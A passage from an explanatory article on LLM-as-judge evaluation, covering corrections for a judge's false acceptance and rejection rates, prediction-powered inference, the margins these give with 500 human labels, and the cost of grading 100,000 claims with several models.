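where *v*ₐ and *v*ᵣ are the squared standard errors of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. This comes to 4.7 points for A and 3.7 for B.

Both margins are wider than the 3.5 points a user could get without the judge, by labelling 500 random claims from the new run and counting the supported ones. The formula is mainly useful when labelling a sample from each new run isn't possible, such as when tracking one generator every week with error rates measured once. It also works when the test set contains extra unsupported claims, as long as they are typical of the generator's real errors.

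### Separate error rates for each generator

Using one generator's error rates to correct another's score can give impossible results. In the test by Priyanka and colleagues, the cheap judge DeepSeek wrongly accepted 3 of T5's 14 unfaithful texts (21.4%) and wrongly rejected 10 of its 96 faithful ones (10.4%). DeepSeek passed 94.5% of Nemotron's texts. Correcting that figure with T5's error rates gives (0.945 − 0.214) / (1 − 0.104 − 0.214), or 107%, when the real share of faithful texts was 92%. DeepSeek had missed nearly all of Nemotron's unfaithful texts and wrongly rejected only 5% of its faithful ones, so the formula subtracted far too few unfaithful texts and added back too many faithful ones.

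Users can at least tell that an impossible score is wrong. Family preference would cause a smaller error that is easier to miss. Suppose 80% of each generator's claims are supported. Haiku rejects 10% of the supported claims from either generator, but accepts 30% of Claude's unsupported claims and 20% of GPT's. Haiku then passes 78% of Claude's claims and 76% of GPT's. If the user corrects both scores with the error rates measured on GPT, GPT's score becomes 80% and Claude's becomes 83%. The correction increases Claude's unearned lead from 2 points to almost 3.

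### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It combines a judge's verdicts on every claim with human labels on a random sample. For a pass rate, the simplest version is

estimate = judge's pass rate on all claims + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the sample

with 1 for supported and 0 for unsupported. The second term is the pass-rate drift with its sign reversed. If the 500 labelled claims are a random sample of a run of 100,000, B's 72% rises by 8 points and A's 84% falls by 4, and both estimates are again 80%.

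The method doesn't assume that error rates carry over from an earlier test, and it also works for averages of ratings and for differences between generators. But the labels have to come from a random sample of the run itself, not from a test set with planted errors.

| Method, with 500 labels | Margin with judge A | Margin with judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
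| Correction formula | 4.7 points | 3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, simplest version | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| The same, with the judge's verdicts weighted by how well they predict the labels | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |

With the weighted version, 500 labels combined with judge B's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 950 labels without a judge. For judge A, the equivalent is about 780 labels. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. This limit will often apply when a small judge grades a large model, although having the source to read may make up for some of the difference in capability.

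The labels also have to cover every generator. With 500 labels for each of two generators, judge B could measure the gap between them to within about 3.6 points. That is too imprecise to separate two good generators that differ by 2 points, however many claims the judge grades.

### The cost of 100,000 claims

Suppose each claim takes 3,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, enough for a verdict with quoted evidence. A run of 100,000 claims then uses 300 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens. At list prices, that costs $55 on Haiku 5.5 ($30 for input and $25 for output) and $550 on Haiku 4.5 ($300 for input and $250 for output).

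Two adjustments narrow the cost gap. Haiku 5.5 uses about 1.25 times as many tokens for the same text, which raises its cost to about $69 if the ratio also holds for output. It also has to reason before it answers, and every 100 tokens of reasoning per claim add $5 to the run.

| Judge | Cost of 100,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, list price | $55 |
| Haiku 5.5, adjusted for its tokenizer | $69 |
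| The same, with 500 tokens of reasoning per claim | $94 |
| The same, with 2,000 tokens of reasoning per claim | $169 |
| Haiku 4.5 | $550 |
| Opus 5.5, without reasoning | $2,200 |
| Fable 5.2, without reasoning | $4,400 |

Nobody has published how many reasoning tokens Haiku 5.5 uses to check a claim. In Willison's test, a pelican drawing at low effort took about 1,900 output tokens, including those for the drawing itself, so 2,000 reasoning tokens should be a cautious estimate for a verdict at low effort. The default effort is medium, so the user has to set it to low.

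Anthropic offers 50% off for batch processing, which suits grading runs when the results aren't urgent. It also offers up to 90% off input that the model has recently processed, which helps when many claims share one source. With the batch discount alone, the run with 500 tokens of reasoning costs about $47.

Human labels cost far more than any of this. Two people need 50 hours in total to label 500 claims, which costs $1,500 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. Labelling 500 claims for each of four generators costs $6,000, more than running Fable 5.2 on every claim.

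The costs of a referral system are split in a similar way. If 17% of the claims went to Opus 5.5, the same share that Jev referred on HaluEval, Opus would add about $370 to Haiku's $94. Having one person audit 400 claims would take 20 hours and cost $600. The total would be about $1,070, roughly half the cost of using Opus for every claim, with the audit making up more than half of the total. Dropping the audit would save more than any change to the cheap judge, but the user would no longer know how many errors the judges share.
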